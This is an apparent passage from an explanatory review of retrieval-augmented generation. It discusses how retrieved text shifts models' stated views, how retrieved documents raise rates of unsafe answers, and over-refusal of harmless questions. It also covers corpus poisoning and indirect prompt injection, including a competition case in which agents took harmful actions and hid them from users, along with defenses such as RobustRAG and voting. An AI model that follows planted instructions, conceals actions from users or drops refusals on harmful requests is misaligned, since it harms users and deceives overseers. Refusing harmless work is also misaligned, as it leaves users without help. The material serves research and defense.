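Raising k, the number of retrieved chunks, makes it more likely that the answer reaches the window, but it can also bring in more rivals. If the model can't answer from parametric memory, then roughly

accuracy = P(k) × A(k)

where P(k) is the chance that the evidence is among the top k chunks, and A(k) is the model's accuracy when it is. In an invented example, going from 5 chunks to 20 raises P from 80% to 90% but lowers A from 92% to 80%. Overall accuracy falls slightly, from 73.6% to 72%, even though the search finds the answer more often.

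Liu's result for neutral filler offers little reassurance about retrieval, because retrievers select for similarity and tend to rank near-copies of the evidence first. The first few of these rivals also do the most harm. At 2,048 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B's loss was 1.37 nats with one rival, 2.24 with two and 3.45 with six or more. Cutting k from 20 to 10 may therefore help little if the two closest rivals remain.

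Liu recommends removing duplicates and resolving contradictions before the text reaches the model, and treats this as more important than shortening the text. For example, if the shop removed the 2023 policy from the index, its chatbot would receive the right policy whatever the value of k.

The shop's solution doesn't work when the near-copies are all valid, as with annual statements, and the best k depends on the collection. A builder can find it by repeating Seekr's comparison on a set of test questions. The difference in answer quality between supplying the correct chunk alone and supplying it with its neighbors shows how much crowding hurts. If the difference is small, a larger k can find more answers with little loss of quality. If it is large, filtering by year or document before the search is likely to help more than changing k.

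## Can what a model reads during a session change its stated views and its refusals?

The experiments so far measured how retrieved text changes factual answers. If the context window acts as a model's working worldview, it should also affect the model's stated opinions, such as its position on gun control, and which requests it refuses. Researchers have found effects on both, but their size varies a great deal with the model and the text.

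### Stated views before and after

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a set of questions, gave them a task that filled the window with text, and then asked the same questions again. They use "belief" for something observable. A stated belief is the position a model gives when asked for one. They also recorded behavior, meaning which tool or action the model chose in a task where each choice implied a position. A belief shift is a change from

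p(answer | question) to p(answer | question, context)

This definition implies nothing about an inner state. It also covers every case where RAG works. Suppose the shop's chatbot guesses "30 days" when it has no document. If it reads the current returns policy and answers "14 days" instead, its belief has shifted in this sense, as it should.

The models did one of four tasks between the two rounds of questions. In the debate task, two models from different families took opposite sides for ten rounds. In the persuasion task, one model tried to change the other's position with a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. Both tasks used 30 moral dilemmas and 30 requests that one model had accepted and the other had refused. The other two tasks used 51 survey questions on politics, such as whether to ban single-use plastics. In the reading task, the model received up to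 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing. In the research task, it searched the web on the same subjects and took notes.

The table gives the percentage of positions that changed, leaving out persuasion.

| Model | Debate: stated | Debate: behavior | Reading: stated | Reading: behavior | Research: stated | Research: behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
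| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |

GPT-5 changed more than half its stated positions after a debate, and 72.7% when the other model tried to persuade it with facts. The stated positions mostly changed in the early rounds, while behavior kept changing as the conversation went on. The debate figures aren't directly comparable with the reading figures because the questions were different. The debates also used requests the models disagreed on from the start, and such positions may be easier to change. Not all the changes were toward greater risk. Claude often refused the risky requests, which made it more likely to persuade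 the other model that a request was harmful.

The models' stated positions moved toward the politics of the texts they read. Most models started out leaning progressive, so conservative texts could move them further. Reading more of the conservative texts generally produced more change, whereas progressive texts usually changed positions early or not at all. Research changed stated positions less than reading did, probably because the research agent kept short excerpts and summaries instead of long documents.

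The behavior figures show no such difference. GPT-5 changed 10.1% of its choices after reading and 9.9% after research, and Grok 4 changed slightly more after research than after reading. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, since a model can choose differently when it runs the same task twice. The paper's main text doesn't describe a control in which the models answered twice with nothing in between. Such variation must be small for GPT-5's stated political views, because only 1.7% of them changed after research.

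### When a change of view is a fault

A model that reads good evidence should change its answer. Persuasion with facts had the largest effect on GPT-5, and some of those changes may have been reasonable. Moral and political questions have no answer key, so the percentages don't show which changes were justified.

One-sided reading is harder to judge. A committed author argues for the same position whether or not it is right, so the fact that a book takes a side should barely change a reader's view. Its facts and arguments may deserve more weight. To find out which of these the models were responding to, Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each survey topic and tested the models again. In this smaller test, Grok 4 changed its position in 90% of cases after reading the full conservative texts, and also in 90% after reading them without the 200 most relevant sentences.

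Geng and colleagues conclude that the text's overall framing drives the change more than specific information about the topic does. The evidence for this is weak, because a long book has thousands of sentences and many relevant ones could remain after 200 are removed. Grok 4 changed its position in 76.7% of cases when it read only the ten most relevant sentences, which suggests specific content matters too.

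Changes caused by wording alone are easier to judge, because wording carries no evidence. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on contentious political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia by replacing politically loaded terms in a question without changing its substance (an example would be "death tax" for "estate tax"). This reversed the side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. The questions differ from those in the reading test, so the figures allow only a rough comparison, but they suggest that some models' political positions were unstable before the models read anything.

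One possible mechanism is a tendency to repeat text already in the context window. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) measured how much more probable a sentence becomes as a response after it appears in the prompt. They tested 26 models and found an increase even for false sentences and for opinions given in reply to a different survey question. Switching off 2% to 4% of the attention heads largely removed the effect. The effect was smaller in larger models, so it may explain little about a model as large as GPT-5. A model that repeats a sentence also may not adopt its position when answering a new question.

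### Whether the change outlasts the session

Reading doesn't alter a model's weights, so its effect disappears in a new, empty context window. Geng and colleagues asked their questions immediately after the task and did not study how long the changes lasted within a session.

Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026), in *Knowledge After Collapse*, tested whether clearing the context window restores a model's correct answers to factual questions. They chose questions that the model had answered correctly when worded two ways, then had a simulated user insist on a false answer until the model accepted it. When asked again in the same conversation, Llama 3.2 3B gave the correct answer in 8% of cases, compared with 89% in a fresh conversation. Because the two prompts were also worded differently, they ran a stricter comparison on 46 cases with identical final questions. The model answered 16 correctly with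 the full history and 42 when a neutral exchange replaced it.

Clearing the context window did not help every model. Dutta and colleagues tested six larger models through online services, and 79 of 87 answers were correct with the history kept, compared with 75 in a fresh conversation. A reset had few errors to correct because these models usually returned to the right answer on their own.

A new session may also begin with stored notes. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or concern about cost, then gave models tasks where those preferences did not apply. All eight models chose worse settings for their tools. The rate of degraded settings was 0.38 to 0.83 with these memories, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral ones. The researchers had refined the scenarios to expose the problem, so ordinary use probably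 triggers it less often.

### Refusals with Wikipedia in the window

Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and most safety research tests this without retrieved documents. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, An, Zhang and Dredze (2025) tested whether answering from a reputable, vetted collection makes a model safer. They used 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models, all now old, including Llama 3, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, a keyword search supplied five paragraphs from English Wikipedia, and the prompt told the model to use only those documents. Another model, Llama Guard 2, classified each response as safe or unsafe.

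Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently with retrieval, mostly by giving more unsafe answers. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Its unsafe answers covered 7 of 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of the increase, since just 5.3% of the retrieved sets included a document the judges classed as unsafe. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers for several models.

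| Model | No documents | Only safe documents | At least one unsafe document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |

Unsafe documents had a much stronger effect, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the two sources of unsafe answers add up as follows:

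0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

Safe documents therefore accompanied about 82% of the model's unsafe answers. But the label "safe" is approximate, because the researchers counted a document as unsafe only when two automated judges agreed. Some of the "safe" documents may have contained usable information.

An and colleagues read a sample of these cases and saw two patterns. Sometimes the model used harmless information from a document for a harmful purpose. Other times, it added knowledge from parametric memory that it had withheld without documents, even though the prompt told it to use only the documents. They suspect that safety training covers direct requests but not summarizing sources, so the model treats the request as ordinary summarizing. They did not test this explanation.

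Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed under 1% overall, so the increase is not inevitable. Gemma 7B's figures were also low, but they are misleading because the model was poor at using documents of any kind. It refused 22.2% of harmless questions even though the retrieved passages contained the answer.

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, which tested five models with access to Wikipedia or the web. On one set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini's refusals fell from 96% to 85% with Wikipedia, and Llama 3.2 3B's fell from 98% to 86%. Instructing the models to consider safety usually restored some of the lost refusals. In further tests on the Llama model, a single document caused most of the drop, and adding more documents or making the search more accurate made little difference. Yu and colleagues concluded that the presence of retrieved text matters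 more than its content.

### Separating the documents' content from their presence

Testing that conclusion requires controlling which documents the model receives. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) did this in *RAG-Safety-Bench* with 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere on Wikipedia. They put every question to five open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a set of documents that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents.

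The table gives the percentage of these harmful questions that each model answered correctly. The percentage of responses that automated judges called harmful was lower but followed a similar pattern.

| Model | No documents | Documents with the answer | On-topic documents without it | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
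| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The rate of harmful responses was highest in all five models when the documents contained the answer. On-topic documents without the answer raised the rate clearly in Qwen and slightly in Phi. In the other three models, the rate with these documents was about the same as without documents, or lower. Every model behaved most safely with random documents, which is strong evidence against the idea that any added text weakens refusals.

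The low rates with random documents may reflect missing information rather than better safeguards. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated refusals in which a model was unwilling to help from those in which it said the documents lacked the information. Random documents produced many more of the second kind, which offers no protection if the next search finds the answer. A model should respond the same way to a harmless question when the context is insufficient, so counting all refusals together would misattribute these responses to safety training.

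A narrower version of An and colleagues' main finding still holds. Retrieval can make a model less safe even when the documents come from a source as reputable as Wikipedia. Harmless documents alone can have this effect, but only in some models. In one example, Qwen stated that the documents lacked the information and then supplied it from what it had learned in training, much as An's group had observed.

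Their conclusion that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it is only partly right. Phi and Llama were the two safest models both with and without documents. Qwen was third safest without documents but the least safe with documents that contained the answer or covered the topic. The new results also don't support their claim that longer contexts alone increase unsafe behavior.

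The harm rates are less certain than the ordering of the conditions. Three automated judges agreed only moderately about which responses were harmful, and the average harm rate ranged from 14% to 20% depending on the judge. Each model answered each question once per condition, and the largest model had 14 billion parameters.

### Web pages and agents

Web pages vary more than Wikipedia articles, and many pages about a dangerous subject are written to warn people. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real pages related to 320 harmful requests and rated each page from strongly opposed to openly helpful. They gave the pages to eight open models working as agents. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 (a safe refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

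| Page in the window | Average harm score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Off-topic page | 1.72 |
| On-topic page that opposes the request | 2.25 |
| On-topic page that helps with it | 2.91 |
| All on-topic pages | 2.66 |

Even pages that opposed the request raised the average score by 25%. The results agree with *RAG-Safety-Bench* for the three models that appear in both studies, even though that study found that on-topic documents without the answer had little effect on most models. With opposing pages, the score for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 1.97 to 2.90, while the score for Llama-3.1-8B rose only from 1.76 to 1.93 and the score for Gemma-3-12B fell slightly. Four of the eight models that Nawal and colleagues tested belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which raises the average.

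The effect was much smaller in most closed models. Opposing pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and a Claude Sonnet model by less than 0.1 points, and those of two Gemini models by 0.39 and 0.61. None of these models is current, so the results are weak evidence of how today's strongest models behave.

Off-topic pages had almost no effect, which suggests that retrieved text affects refusals mainly on its own subject. Similarly, bad advice in documents did not lead to misaligned behavior in general in a newer model. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro documents containing reckless advice about money or sports, then asked it questions mostly on other subjects. The judge rated fewer than 1% of the responses as misaligned.

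Agents also retrieve records of their own earlier work, which can have a similar effect. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes cases in which a record that was harmless in itself turned a safe response into an unsafe one. The records describe how to carry out a task, and in sensitive situations the agent sometimes followed those steps when it would otherwise have held back.

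### Refusing harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. For example, a doctor may ask a legitimate question and get search results that include something dangerous. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) combined harmless and harmful questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions and Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%. Llama refused more often as the amount of harmful text grew. It refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law.

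Some of the refusals in Llama's figure may be proper abstentions. The prompt told the models to use only the passages, and Maskey and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it said the question could not be answered and offered something else. When harmful passages replace useful ones, the context may not contain enough information to answer the question, and in that case such a reply is correct.

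To reduce these refusals, the researchers edited the network's internal numbers while it wrote. They averaged those numbers over harmless questions that the model had answered and over harmless questions that it had refused, then took the difference:

v = average(answered) − average(refused)

Adding a multiple of v at one layer moves the model toward answering. This lowered Llama's refusals of harmless questions from 53.4% to 4.3% and Qwen's to zero. The researchers chose the layer and the multiple using part of the test set, which can make the results look better than they would be on new questions. They state that the method preserves legitimate refusals but give no figures for harmful questions, which are needed to check whether the model also became more willing to answer those.

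### Testing the system that people will use

Safety test results for a model without retrieval do not show how safe the same model is with retrieval. Adding retrieval can make a model more or less safe, and the size of the change varies too much between models to predict from the first test. Qwen would have looked safer than Gemma and Ministral without documents, but less safe than both with documents that held the answer. Tests without retrieval can also exaggerate a risk. An and colleagues found that most attack prompts developed against Llama-3-8B without documents stopped working once documents were in the context window.

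A builder therefore needs to test the model with the documents it will receive in use, including cases where the collection contains a harmful answer. The builder should record whether each refusal reflects unwillingness or missing information. The tests should also include harmless questions with some harmful text among the results, because a system that refuses those may look safe while failing its users. For a system that answers political or moral questions, the builder can ask the same questions before and after a long session. The builder can also repeat them with nothing in between to measure how much the answers vary without the session.

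Most of these studies tested models without the filters that a finished product may have. Nawal and colleagues added one that checked each response before release. With the filter on, 5.1% of responses were harmful when the model used retrieval, compared with 3.6% when it did not. The filter wrongly flagged 21% to 25% of acceptable responses. All of the documents in these studies were genuine or came from the experimenters, so the results do not cover text that an attacker has planted in the collection.

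## What changes when outsiders can write what is retrieved?

Anyone can publish a web page, and almost anyone can edit Wikipedia. Companies' document collections also contain text written by outsiders, such as customer reviews, emails and suppliers' documents. If a search covers such text, an outsider can influence a model's answers without access to the model.

Outsiders can influence what is retrieved in three main ways. In corpus poisoning, someone places a false document in the collection, such as a post on the online shop's help forum claiming that customers have 90 days to return an item. In indirect prompt injection, the planted text contains an instruction to the model, for example to send customers to another website. The third way, which marketers call generative engine optimization, is usually legal and often harmless. Companies write web pages so that AI search engines will retrieve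 them and repeat their content.

### One stream of text

Greshake, Endres and colleagues were the first to describe indirect prompt injection, in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They tested Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, and found that instructions on a web page could affect the model even when the user couldn't see them. They argue that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions.

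In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately. A language model doesn't separate instructions from data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Developers can mark retrieved passages as data and train models to prioritize the operator's instructions. Both measures make attacks harder, but David C thinks it may never be possible to prevent them completely.

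False documents and promotional pages can both influence the answer because the context in p(answer | question, context) is one sequence of tokens, with no separate record of who wrote which part. The forum post and the shop's official policy therefore reach the model in the same form. A label can name the source, but the label is also text, and the model may give it too little weight.

### Two conditions for an attack

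Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, were the first to describe corpus poisoning aimed at a particular answer. They point out that a planted text has to meet two conditions: the search must retrieve it, and the model must then give the false answer. For a single planted text,

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer | retrieved)

In one test, Zou and colleagues added five texts for each target question to a collection of about 2.7 million, and the system gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time. The size of the collection offers little protection, because a planted text only has to match the question more closely than the few passages that would otherwise be retrieved. The attacker does have to guess the question in advance. Planting the texts may be easier than it sounds. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's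 documents.

### False documents and recent models

The models in that study are now old, but newer ones are also vulnerable. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested eight models by adding one short false passage per question to the collection and giving the models the top five search results. It used five kinds of false passage and three sets of 100 questions that the system had answered correctly before the attack. GPT-5.5 gave an answer containing the false claim for 29% to 91% of the questions, depending on the set and the kind of passage. The range was 25% to 67% for GPT-4o and 40% to 99% for the later GPT-5.2, so newer models were not always safer.

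These rates are probably too high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every answer that contained the false claim, including answers that rejected it. Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured this effect in *Prevented is Not Protected* by giving Llama-3-8B one planted passage for each of 100 HotpotQA questions. The attacker's answer appeared in 60 replies, but a second model classified only 35 as endorsing it and 9 as uncertain. The attacker's answer also appeared in 17 replies when the collection contained no planted text.

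*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) shows that some successful attacks are more harmful than others. Attacks succeeded in 7 of 15 scenarios against GPT-5.3 and 9 of 15 against Claude Sonnet 4.6, a sample too small to rank the two models. But only one of the Claude responses counted as a safety violation, compared with five from GPT-5.3.

One false search result can mislead an agent even when it can keep searching. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) tested this with 587 questions about four invented worlds, described in 15,476 articles. The models could not answer from parametric memory, so they had to compare sources. Placing one false article at the top of the first search results lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 65.1% to 18.2%, although the true articles were still available and the agent could use its tools for up to 100 rounds. GPT-5 hardly searched more than before, averaging 6.6 tool calls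 per question instead of 6.5, and the models' stated confidence stayed high.

People using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it. The sample was small and came from one world, but it shows that the questions were answerable. The experimenters ranked the article first themselves, so the test doesn't show how hard that would be for an attacker.

### Hidden instructions

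The security company Gray Swan AI, together with several AI developers and government institutes, tested prompt injection in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and its final reply hid this from the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

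The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both models from 2025. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for attacks of a single turn, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. But attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts at a rate of 0.5% would include at least one success with a probability of

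1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

These rates are far lower than those for false documents, partly because the attacker's task was harder. Developers also train models to ignore instructions in retrieved text, whereas a model that repeats a plausible false document is using its context as RAG is designed to work. The success rate also seems to depend on what the instruction asks for. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five attacks, one of which used an instruction to get a wrong answer rather than a harmful action. GPT-5.2's replies contained that answer 91% to 99% of the time.

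### Pages written for AI search

Most people who write pages for AI search want to sell something, and their pages can cause problems for retrieval even though their claims may be true. In experiments for *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026), AI-written pages optimized for search crowded out other sources. Answers stayed accurate, so an accuracy test would not have revealed that they depended on fewer kinds of source. When the added pages were deliberately misleading, they reached 19% exposure in results ranked by BM25, a common keyword method. Rankers based on language models resisted them better but cost much more to run. The experiments did not take place on the live web, so they don't show how often this happens in real searches.

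When few reliable sites cover a subject, a promotional or propaganda page may be the closest match to a query, so its presence in an answer doesn't prove that someone manipulated the search. A filter for attacks would have nothing to detect in that case, so the remedy is to publish better pages or have the model abstain. The shortage of good pages also makes these subjects the easiest to influence on purpose.

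### Answering from each passage separately

In ordinary RAG, one planted passage can affect how the model uses all the others, because they share a context window. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a defense called RobustRAG. It asks the model the question once for each passage, with only that passage in the window, and then combines the answers, leaving out any reply of "I don't know".

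Suppose the shop's search returns five passages, and the fifth is the planted forum post. The table shows the separate answers in two cases.

| Passage | Four genuine passages give the period | Only one does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 2 | 14 days | I don't know |
| 3 | 14 days | I don't know |
| 4 | 14 days | I don't know |
| 5 (planted) | 90 days | 90 days |
| Votes | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

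In the first case, the attacker can write anything in the fifth passage and still lose. More generally, if the genuine passages give the leading answer w votes and the runner-up r votes, m planted passages can't change the result when

w − r > m

In the first case, 4 − 0 is greater than 1, so the answer is safe. In the second case, 1 − 0 is not greater than 1, and the vote is a tie. A second planted passage would make the planted answer win. The planted passage also takes one of the five places, so it could push out the only passage with the right answer.

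Plain voting works for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers can word the same thing differently, such as "14 days" and "two weeks". RobustRAG therefore counts how many of the separate answers contain each keyword and has the model write a final answer from the common ones. Another version, better suited to long answers, adds up each possible next token's probabilities across the separate runs.

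Xiang and colleagues tested the keyword version of RobustRAG on 100 questions about recent news, with ten Google results each and Mistral-7B as the model. Without an attack, it answered 71% correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. With one false passage among the ten, ordinary RAG fell to 16% and RobustRAG scored 72%. For 38% of the questions, they could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever a single planted passage contained. That proof matters because attackers who know how a defense works can often design around it, and tests with existing attacks don't show whether they can.

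The method was 1.2 to 3.7 times slower than ordinary RAG. It also works poorly for questions that require several passages. If one passage names the director of *Parasite* and another gives the director's year of birth, both runs may output "I don't know" because neither passage is enough alone. Putting passages into small groups helps but leaves fewer votes.

The most serious limitation of voting for company documents is that a company may state a rule in only one place, so a single planted passage can produce a tie. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that no method can reliably recover the answer from the passages alone unless the useful ones outnumber the planted ones. Voting also counts legitimate but outdated documents, so several copies of the shop's 2023 policy would outvote the current one.

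### How other defenses fared

Zhurekbay and colleagues tested RobustRAG and four other published defenses against their five attacks. The table gives the lowest and highest percentage of answers that contained the false claim, across all the attacks and question sets.

| Defense | Method | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 41–94 | 40–99 |
| Paraphrase | Rewords the question before the search | 32–95 | 34–99 |
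| InstructRAG | Tells the model to be skeptical | 45–92 | 13–37 |
| TrustRAG | Filters out suspicious passages | 40–78 | 32–87 |
| RobustRAG | Answers from passages separately | 14–39 | 8–37 |
| AstuteRAG | Compares passages with the model's own knowledge | 19–86 | 4–12 |

RobustRAG was the only defense that helped both models substantially against every attack. AstuteRAG worked better with GPT-5.2, presumably because that model already knew most of the answers. AstuteRAG would probably help less with questions about a shop's private policy. Skeptical instructions can backfire in small models. When Dahal and Xiong added a warning about unreliable evidence to Llama-3-8B's prompt, the share of answers that endorsed the planted claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA.

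*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) is designed to lose less information than RobustRAG. It also gets a separate answer from each passage, but a second model then checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The system keeps the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another and gives their full text to the model that writes the final answer. If two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with higher-ranked passages. In the shop's tie, this would give the right answer as long as the genuine policy ranked above the planted post.

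Shen and colleagues report better protection than earlier methods, especially for long answers. With a perfect contradiction checker, the system would keep exactly the genuine passages whenever fewer than half were planted. Their checker scored about 91% on ordinary test pairs and 70% on deliberately difficult ones. The tie-break assumes attackers struggle to reach the top of the results, so it would choose the wrong side in a case like Shah and Ozgur's, where the false article came first.

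*RAGuard* (Kumar, Nielson and colleagues, 2026) combines a retriever trained to rank planted passages lower with a check that compares the model's answers under altered contexts. On one set of questions, the measured success rate of attacks fell to zero. With five passages, the check runs the model six times per question.

A defense can also cause errors. Dahal and Xiong compared answers to the same questions with and without each defense and calculated

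net reduction = attacks prevented − attacks introduced

On HotpotQA, their adapted version of RobustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 15 replies but added it to 15 others, so the total didn't change. On Natural Questions, it reduced the number of replies containing the attacker's answer from 64 to 42 out of 100. The scoring method also affects these results. TrustRAG appeared to prevent 20 attacks on HotpotQA and cause 20 others to succeed, but when the researchers read those replies, they confirmed 16 of the preventions and only 6 of the new successes. In the other 14 apparent successes, the model had mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

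Attacks are harder to defend against when they plant more passages. Fasolino similarly found that the model lost more correct answers as more passages were altered. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that look for unusual patterns in the retriever's scores. On HotpotQA, two of the detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when each question had one planted passage, but none of 96 when each had five. When planted passages fill most of the window, they no longer stand out from the rest.

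Voting and filtering protect the content of an answer, but they don't limit what an agent can do with its tools. To defend against hidden instructions, David C recommends restricting the agent's actions with fixed rules outside the model. One such rule is that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, a chatbot that reads customer reviews couldn't issue refunds. It could still repeat the false 90-day period, because answering a question requires no special privileges.

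## What has gone wrong in systems people actually use?

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers chose the documents and knew what was in the context window. Auditors of commercial products usually see only the answer and some links, so they can count wrong answers but often have to guess whether the search or the model caused them.

### Legal research tools

Legal publishers have marketed retrieval as a way to stop AI tools from inventing cases. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested such claims on three products in the spring of 2024: Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick the ones the tools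 got wrong. People with legal expertise scored every answer by hand. Another scorer independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original scores on 85% of them.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. An answer that faithfully repeated a decision that a later court had overruled therefore counted too. They also compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had listed, to work out the likely causes. The table gives percentages, and one answer could have several causes.

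| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65 | 42 | 20 |
| Incomplete answers | 18 | 25 | 62 |
| Hallucinated answers | 17 | 33 | 17 |
| *Likely causes of the hallucinated answers:* | | | |
| Search missed the best sources | 47 | 20 | 34 |
| Source did not apply to the question | 38 | 23 | 34 |
| Model misread or misreasoned | 28 | 61 | 49 |

Nearly half of Ask Practical Law AI's complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with about a fifth of Lexis+ AI's. The two look equally reliable in the third row only because Ask Practical Law AI so often gave no complete answer.

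The lower rows suggest that the products need different fixes. Lexis+ AI's errors came mostly from its sources. Asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. Westlaw more often found useful material but misread it. In one answer, it said a court had recognized users' property rights in the online game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described an announcement by the company being sued.

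AI legal research tools applied outdated law both when their sources were outdated and when their sources discussed the change. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI applied the "undue burden" standard for abortion laws, which the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022. It cited a decision that described the old standard but had not itself been overruled, so marking overruled cases as invalid would not have caught the error. Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake even though it cited three articles that discussed the change, one of them in its title.

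Magesh and colleagues could see which documents a tool had retrieved, but not which passages it gave the model. When an answer relied on a decision from the wrong court, they couldn't tell whether the passage failed to identify the court or the model ignored that information. The citations were also incomplete, since some of Westlaw's false statements came from overruled cases that it did not cite. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and hides cases flagged as overruled, which would remove the links a lawyer most needs to check.

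The questions were deliberately hard, so the rates do not describe everyday use. LexisNexis also released a new version soon after the test. GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated more often than any of the three products, so retrieval seems to have helped, though far less than advertised.

### A medical system with every stage open to view

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) built the system they tested, which let them examine every stage. It was not a commercial product, but they based its parts on a review of 29 published medical systems. The retriever supplied 16 passages for each of 200 questions, half from real patients and half in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B answered each question with and without the passages. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgments about the passages, citations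 and answers.

Only 22% of the passages the search returned supported any of the facts a correct answer needed. Together, the 16 passages covered 33% of those facts, so the models had to supply the rest from parametric memory or leave them out.

The models also made poor use of what the search did find. About 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited about half of the relevant passages available. Llama's citations were relevant about as often, but it cited little more than a quarter of the relevant passages. Both models picked relevant passages more often than chance would predict, but not often enough to make up for the poor search results.

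With retrieval, the factual accuracy of the answers fell by up to 6% and their completeness by up to 5%. The experts agreed only moderately on which statements were accurate, so small differences in accuracy are uncertain. But the same experts judged all the answers to a given question, so comparisons between those answers are more reliable than the absolute scores. Llama's accuracy was more than 8% lower when it cited irrelevant passages than when it cited relevant ones.

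Removing irrelevant passages and rewriting the search query improved results on two harder sets of exam questions. Llama gained 12% on one and 8.2% on the other, while GPT-4o gained 3.4% and 6.6%. Both models are now old, and a stronger one might ignore more of the irrelevant text.

### News questions

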